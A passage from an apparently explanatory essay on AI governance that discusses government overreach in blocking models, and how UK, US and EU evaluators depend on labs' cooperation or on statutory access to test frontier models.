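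Government overreach is the hardest objection to answer, because a government that can block a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and an administration that disliked Anthropic could hold up its models over a disputed test while approving a friendlier company's. A law can make this harder by having one body report the facts and another decide what to do, by requiring written reasons and by letting companies appeal to a court. Anthropic's draft sets a high threshold for government action, which protects labs from justified orders as well as arbitrary ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", but whether that would restrain a determined president depends more on the courts than on evaluators.

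### Do government evaluators escape the problem?

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has the backing of the British state, takes no money from labs and cannot go bankrupt. It still needs the labs' permission, because no statute obliges a lab to give it a model. Anthropic broke no law when it declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. White refused Parliament the METR evidence in a letter to Byrne, and in the same letter called the company's relationship with the government a "partnership" and its work with the institute an "important collaboration".

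Byrne's committee can order people to hand over papers, but the House of Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and most of the papers the committee wants are probably in California. The British government also has reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their AI in public services. A minister who hopes for investment from a lab may be as reluctant to offend it as a nonprofit that hopes for access.

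American government evaluators also depend largely on the labs' goodwill. In May 2026 the government announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that these were renegotiated versions of Biden-era agreements. Trump then gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for reviews, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* describes those reviews as voluntary too, and the labs had not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them.

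Hashim and colleagues think that MONITOR's licensing system would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that labs do not feel free to refuse the administration's testing even though it is voluntary. A government with no legal right to test can still penalise refusal through contracts, export rules and public attacks. But that pressure depends on who is in office and their current priorities, so an evaluator that relies on it depends on the president's goodwill instead of the lab's. The European Commission's experts are in a more secure position because a statute gives them a right of access, and a company fined for refusing them can challenge the fine in court.
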